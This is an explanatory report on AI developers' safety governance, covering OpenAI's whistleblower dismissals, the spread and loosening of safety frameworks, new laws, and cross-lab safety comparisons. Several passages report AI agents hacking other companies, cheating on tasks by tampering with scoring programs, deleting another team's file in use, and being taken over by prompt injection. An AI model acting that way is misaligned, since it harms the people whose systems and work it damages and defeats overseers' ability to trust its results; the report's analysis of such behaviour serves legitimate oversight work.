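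OpenAI has since built new monitors and run them on the records of that incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. Engineers built the monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so monitors built before the incident might have done worse. Still, the employees had identified the right weakness, and the company found a remedy once it looked for one. Their emails had failed because the remedy would have taken time, and the company acted only after the hacking. OpenAI says it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

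Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI had brought in to study the Hugging Face breach.

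The three fired employees deny giving confidential information to outsiders. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. Wang admits opening an executive's email but says that it was an accident, that a fault in OpenAI's systems made it possible, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers, adds that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the breach, and criticizes OpenAI for publishing no evidence.

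Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets, and safety researchers handle some of the most sensitive ones. But whoever is right, the dismissals may silence other staff. In their open letter of 8 October, the three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). SB 53 might not have helped the three, since an outside research group is not among the recipients it names. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

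### Working on the industry from outside

Several former employees found roles that outlasted the news coverage. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review the hacking incidents of 2026. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit, and called the training pauses of summer 2026 "a good first step". He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and said that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

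Insiders who leave and become outside evaluators regain some of the information they lost, but only when a developer gives them access. They also depend on employees who will talk to them, so the dispute over Korbak, Balesni and Wang matters beyond OpenAI.

### Do departures make a company less safe?

The main argument for staying is that every safety-minded person who leaves makes it harder for the others to be heard. Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever, Superalignment had nobody with enough political capital to win chips for it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left by August 2024. Rosie Campbell resigned later that year and cited a change in the company's culture since key colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Exits can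 therefore lead to more exits, because the most worried people tend to go first and leave fewer allies behind.

These figures overstate how many people left in protest, since people also leave for better jobs. John Schulman, one of those who left in August, said OpenAI had supported alignment research and that he wanted to do more of it himself at Anthropic.

Those who resigned can reply that they had already lost the argument, and Superalignment's history mostly supports them. Sutskever lost his influence by voting against Altman, and had stopped working at OpenAI six months before he formally left. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing grew worse after that vote, while a sixth said it had existed from the beginning. Leike had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders "for quite some time" when he resigned. Another year of refused requests would probably have achieved little.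 The case for staying is stronger for people like Campbell's colleagues, who still had working projects and lost the people who had defended them.

Most of the safety researchers also wasted much of their bargaining power by leaving one at a time and explaining their reasons afterwards, when OpenAI could no longer keep them by making concessions. The staff who demanded Altman's return had acted together. A joint threat from the researchers might still have failed, because 30 people were only about 4% of OpenAI's staff at the time of the crisis.

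Researchers who resigned could still use their skills elsewhere in the industry. Leike went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025) and continued his alignment research there. That may have made Anthropic's models safer, but it did not help the team he had left at OpenAI.

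## Did safety frameworks spread to rival developers, and did they hold?

OpenAI could neglect its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team partly because nobody had written down how much the team would get each year. A safety framework is meant to prevent such vagueness by having the developer state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by December 2025.

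### How a framework works

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it asked developers to specify the limits beyond which a model would be too dangerous, the protections they needed, the tests that would give early warning, their response if a model passed the limits, and a way for outsiders to check that they kept their word.

Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons show the steps.

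1. Name a dangerous ability. Here it is helping someone make a weapon that could kill a great many people.
2. Set a threshold. Anthropic chose the point at which a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
3. Test for it. Anthropic has measured how much a model helps novices, whether it can carry out the steps of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answers questions about laboratory work.
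4. Tie the threshold to safeguards. Anthropic calls the required set ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It includes the classifiers that block dangerous conversations, as well as security measures against the theft of a model's weights.
5. Decide what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Under the original policy, Anthropic would hold the model back and, if necessary, stop training more powerful ones.

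Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

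A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous year's AI instead, every model might look like a small step, even if several steps together enabled a novice to build a weapon. Meta's thresholds depend on whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. On one reading of that phrase, Meta's model could fall back under the threshold if a rival released an equally dangerous one.

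### Why conditional promises appealed to builders

METR wanted frameworks to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Suppose a developer promises to stop for six months if its next model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. For a builder who puts the chance of that at 2%, the expected delay is about four days, while for a safety researcher who puts it at 50%, it is three months. Both can support the same commitment because each expects the tests to prove them right. The pause letter of March 2023, by contrast, had called for every developer to stop at once for the full six months.

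Some safety researchers also thought it was better to ask developers for frameworks than for a pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post from October 2023, argued that supporters of a pause had no coherent policy, whereas frameworks were a concrete proposal that developers could adopt immediately. METR was more cautious and expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. It edited its page that month after readers worried that it was offering frameworks as a substitute for regulation or an immediate global pause.

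Keeping the promises took some work. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In its log of changes, Anthropic admits that one round was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months so that staff could test more carefully.

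A safety framework restricts a developer most when a model reaches a threshold, so the developer has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the rules. METR foresaw part of this problem and suggested that developers could reserve the right to continue if rivals were rushing ahead and every other remedy had failed. A developer that used this exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

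### Who adopted frameworks, and why?

| Developer | First framework | What probably set the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | ARC Evals' proposal, with the UK's AI summit weeks away |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Anthropic's example and a request from the UK government |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The Seoul summit, four days later |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
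| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | The same deadline |

The evidence of persuasion is strongest for Anthropic. When it announced its policy, it said that the work of ARC Evals, an outside safety group, had inspired its approach. However, Anthropic's founders already shared the group's worries.

Anthropic hoped to start a race to the top, and in 2026 it claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Governments were also pressing them. Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies, as it notes in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. So OpenAI might have written a safety policy that winter even without Anthropic's example.

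Companies borrowed from their rivals' frameworks, though governments may have decided when they published their own. OpenAI says in the notes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

The largest group of developers took up safety frameworks after the AI summit in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The 16 included Zhipu from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. In August 2024 METR had only three frameworks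 to compare. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of the French summit in February 2025.

A public deadline therefore prompted large companies to publish frameworks after they had ignored Anthropic's example for more than a year. But nobody could punish a company for missing it. By December 2025, ten of the original 16 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other six, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI on its devices. Four more companies had signed up after the summit, and two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, had published frameworks.

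There were doubts from the beginning. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that four developers had promised at Bletchley to let officials test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so.

### How strong were the texts?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the texts of the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and records which elements each one contains.

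| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Promises to stop development were less common than safeguards on finished products. METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, four of the ten original signatories that published one. All four had accepted the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control. They met the deadline but left out one of the most demanding things they had agreed to.

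METR's count shows whether a condition exists, but not how strict it is. A company that would stop at some vaguely worded point counts the same as one with an exact threshold. Longterm Wiki reports that SaferAI, an independent non-profit that rates developers' risk management, gave the major frameworks low scores for specificity, between 1.9 and 2.2 out of 5. These scores deserve some caution because the wiki is a second-hand source. It also says that 20 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, but 20 seems to be the number that had promised one.

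### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework to say that if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it might lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

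Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of FLI, which had organised the pause letter. Fortune quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements, which sounds looser than the full text. Under the full text, OpenAI must announce any change, which would make it hard to relax its rules quietly.

The other conditions offer less protection. Being "more protective" than a rival with hardly any safeguards is a very low standard. And once one company has released a model that can help make a weapon, each further such model adds less to the danger. Each developer could honestly decide that relaxing its own rules would make little difference, until none of them had strict rules left. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions applied.

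The same revision ended mandatory testing for persuasion, the ability to manipulate people's opinions. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the new version was better organised and took more account of models that might misbehave inside the company. But OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, so Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

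### Did Anthropic drop its promise to pause alone?

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in an early version of the policy, quoted by PC Gamer. The company wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Anthropic began to loosen some details of its policy as its models improved. The 2023 version had required stricter safeguards for any model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this so that the ability would only prompt further tests. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that a would-be terrorist was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by having an employee steal it. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before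 it had to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it introduced later that month.

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the safeguards it thinks every frontier developer should have, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It therefore dropped the promise to pause alone. It made narrower promises for models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or sharply accelerate AI progress.

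| Situation when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will | Promise |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with one has catastrophic risk under control | Delay until its own safety matches theirs |
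| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which a developer would lose the most by stopping, and in which many people had thought the original promise mattered most. The promises to delay also don't cover a model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't yet automate AI research. For that danger, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but doesn't guarantee that it will stop if they prove inadequate.

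Anthropic's old promise had always included an exception in a footnote, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version covered any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

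### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was that it faced a prisoner's dilemma. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

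Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to convince anyone. The American government had become more interested in competition than in safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later models on its own. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

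Williams and Freund explain that the thresholds had also created a bad incentive. If declaring that a model had crossed one would force Anthropic to stop, its staff had a reason to argue that it hadn't. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR word its original proposal, led the rewrite at Anthropic.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Some concluded that no developer's promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might copy its retreat too. They thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if the real problem was a lack of coordination.

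Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the new policy. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use, and it promised to try to match any better safeguard that a rival introduced at a similar cost. It would publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it used only internally. If Anthropic justified going ahead by citing the risks rivals were already taking, its board and an independent trust would have to approve the report. Williams and Freund preferred this to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

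They defend the new policy more convincingly than Anthropic's earlier conduct. If the promise was unrealistic, the people who took it seriously had misjudged the company for more than two years. Anthropic also dropped the promise before it faced the choice, since it says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The new reports still depend heavily on the company's own judgement, because it must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one or if a report on a highly capable model omits important information.

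Anthropic kept the right to pause whenever it chose, and in late 2026 it delayed training its next model. It could therefore pause without the old policy. But a company that pauses by choice can also decide when to resume, and outsiders have no threshold for judging that decision.

### The test of OpenAI's framework

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework. A model at the framework's lower danger level, High, needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the upper level, Critical, also needs them during development. A model is Critical for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

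On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It introduced stricter security and monitoring, but paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

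Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards, which the framework left OpenAI to decide. If the measures it listed on 7 August were enough, work that met them could continue. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work until it had defined a Critical standard and shown that Astra met it.

The framework still seems to have affected a valuable product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its models because of hacking risks. OpenAI did not use its clause about rivals to avoid the delay. But it had disclosed only weeks earlier that its agents had hacked other companies, and it was keeping the White House informed. Those pressures might have slowed Astra even without a written threshold.

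### How voluntary promises became legal duties

In 2023, METR hoped that frameworks would give lawmakers something tested to build on, and they did. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Each framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides whether a model has reached them.

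The law lets developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to "comply with" the rules they publish, so a company that breaks its own rules now risks a penalty. The company can still change the rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Embarrassment and lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent.

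New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also makes large developers publish a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The European Union's code of practice goes further. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they can't list only dangers they have already dealt with. They also agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Of the three texts, this comes closest to the old promise to pause, although the company makes the first judgement. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

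These laws have already changed what developers publish. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The company says it will keep using its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

This arrangement lets each company keep its legal duties apart from its more ambitious promises. It may encourage ambition, since a developer can announce a difficult goal without risking a fine for missing it. But it probably also leaves the strictest promises with the least legal protection. To weaken one, a company may only have to publish a new version and accept the criticism, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

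## Does one developer's example change what its rivals do?

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it still hoped its conduct would improve that of other developers. Amodei calls this a race to the top, meaning that a company shows a responsible practice is possible and market pressure spreads it. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody builds the unsafe kind. He describes three routes. Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Talented people and customers can favour responsible companies, which pushes competitors to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk can help society oversee the whole industry.

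Amodei runs Anthropic, whose strategy this theory justifies, and he has sometimes overstated the evidence for it. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's first safety framework. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon waited for the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, suggests that even OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks may resemble Anthropic's partly because large laboratories faced similar pressure from regulators. To tell whether Anthropic's example influenced its rivals, we would need to know what they would have done without it.

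### Did rivals use what Anthropic published?

In *Anthropic*, notes on the company's early strategy, Matuschak asked whether other laboratories would take any notice of its safety research, and why they would.

Anthropic's example changed what its rivals did in at least one field, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic has long had a team working on this, led by its co-founder Chris Olah. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the work had no commercial value for about four years, and that Anthropic published all of it. In October 2023 the team used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a small language model's internal signals into features that people can recognise, and in May 2024 it did the same with a commercial Claude model. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 within weeks, and that summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders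 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.

So two competitors put staff and computing into safety research that would not earn them money soon. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because Olah had done similar work earlier at Google and OpenAI, and academics were trying sparse autoencoders at about the same time. The work was also cheap by these companies' standards, and neither had to train or release its models differently. In March 2025 DeepMind's team said it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests.

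### Recruits as messengers

Amodei's most specific claim is about hiring. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He adds that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

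He names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks it can mislead the companies that recruits reject. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a practice as their reason for choosing it even if something else decided the matter. The rejected company then gets a false impression of how much that practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the results are usually good anyway.

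Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic attracts its rivals' staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The estimate doesn't show why they moved or whether OpenAI changed anything to keep them. They may have moved because Anthropic was growing fast and its shares were likely to become very valuable. Meta, which was also short of top researchers in the summer of 2025, responded mainly with money, offering some of them pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. It hired Shengjia Zhao, now its chief scientist, from OpenAI.

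Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival loses 30 recruits a year because it lacks a safeguard, and that each would have been worth $2 million a year more to it than the person it hires instead. The rival should then be willing to pay up to $60 million a year for the safeguard. For a company the size of Anthropic in 2025, that would easily cover classifiers that added 1% to the cost of running its models ($27 million), but less than a tenth of the cost of the original version ($640 million). Losing recruits is therefore more likely to make a rival adopt a safeguard after someone else has paid to make it cheap.

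### Claude's delayed release

Anthropic's best early example of restraint had no visible effect on its competitors. The company had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. Amodei says it held the model back for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. Timelines' *Timeline of Anthropic* lists access for selected partners in late 2022 and a wider trial in early 2023.

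OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Amodei thinks Anthropic could arguably have had that success instead, and says that waiting had "real commercial consequences". The sacrifice is believable, since ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and Anthropic spent years catching up.

But OpenAI did not copy the restraint, and Claude may have prompted it to release a chatbot sooner. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. If so, OpenAI knew that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic was holding it back. Anthropic explained its decision publicly only in March 2023, when it launched Claude, and by then the race it had hoped not to start was under way. Google had kept its own chatbots from the public for longer than Anthropic had, and it too stopped waiting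 after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Amodei also says the delay "set the culture of the company". That effect is more plausible, because Anthropic's staff knew about the decision when their rivals did not.

### The dispute over Grok 4

Public criticism from competitors had a quicker result. Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a report on its safety tests. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. He admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found.

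Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It had not published the results. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. It continued to publish cards that autumn, with Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1.

The critics had appealed to a standard that their own employers didn't always meet. Google had published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model that spring, and OpenAI had published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Still, the norm was strong enough that xAI was the exception, and each missing report from another company would have made the criticism easier to dismiss.

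It is less clear that the criticism produced the card. At the end of July xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a report on each covered model. It was also months late in publishing the final version of its safety framework, which has the same date as the card. The scandal over the Hitler posts gave the company another reason to look responsible. Rivals' complaints probably made the missing report more embarrassing, but xAI had also begun to have legal reasons to publish one.

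Writing a report about a finished model costs little, and does not require the developer to make the model any safer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the outer safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, rather than guess. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more questions but also got far more wrong. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but thought GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users who wanted to make biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks.

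Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily let a direct competitor look for embarrassing faults and publish them, even during a commercial dispute. In late July, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said access for safety tests would continue.

The exercise's effects are hard to establish. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before the findings came out, and said that it flattered users less and resisted misuse better. OpenAI already knew about the flattery problem, since it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o over it in April. Neither company had promised to hold a model back if the other found something serious. The exercise involved two developers that already did well on public safety tests, so it put no pressure on those that did badly.

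### How far has practice converged?

If good examples spread, differences between developers should shrink. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. This cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, matters outside tests too. Anthropic found in August that models which learn to cheat in training go on to misbehave in more serious ways.

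Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of these scenarios. An agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
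| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and possibly others | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The developers had not converged. The gap between 4% and 51% is too large to be due to chance. The order of models with similar scores means little, though, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

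The table is not a reliable ranking of how hard each company tried to prevent cheating. Google DeepMind made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A company's values can hardly have changed that much between models, so much of the difference must come from how each model was trained. A developer may work hard to reduce cheating and fail, or get a low rate partly through choices it made for other reasons. Its staffing, its computing budget and any releases it delayed would be better evidence of effort.

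How often models cheat also depends on the setting. In cyber tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, every model checked for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 11% and 14% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one programming test. These models were older than those at the top of Gray Swan's table, so some of the contrast may be real progress. But in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed only what the agents could see. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so a model that looks honest when it works alone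 can behave much worse in a team.

Google's models led on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that 15 different attacks had a 2.3% chance of taking over Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

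Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top", according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This would be Amodei's third route, with an outside tester supplying the information. But Gray Swan has ties to AI developers. It sells them private evaluations, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, and OpenAI's model did best in the cheating test.

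### Meta, open-weight developers and China

Older scores cover more companies and show where companies had converged by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collect results from two Stanford comparisons. The last column gives scores on HarmBench, a demanding set of harmful requests that forms part of the second comparison. A perfect score is 1.

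| Developer and model | HELM AIR | HELM Safety, average | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

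The averages in the middle column look close because they include easy tests. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, all six companies scored between 0.92 and 1.00. By 2025 almost every developer had trained its models to refuse such requests, a precaution that takes little effort and also protects the developer's reputation. The companies differed widely on requests that were harder to handle. The gap remained the following July, when FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of getting round four developers' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

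Meta did about as well as Google on these tests, but its leaders had a different idea of responsible conduct. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open-weight models were safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. On that view, Anthropic is wrong to keep its weights secret. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. But that summer Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published, though by then the company also had commercial reasons to keep its best work to itself.

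Open-weight developers also can't copy some of Anthropic's methods. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own computers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such a filter out. Kolter advises companies that host an open-weight model themselves to look for one that behaves reasonably by default. Developers can work towards that by filtering the training data or trying to misuse the model before they publish it. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, so gpt-oss is a more useful example for other open-weight developers than Claude is. Nvidia, despite its poor result on prompt injection, is now working with Gray Swan on 12 new safety tests, partly to cover the risks of open-weight models.

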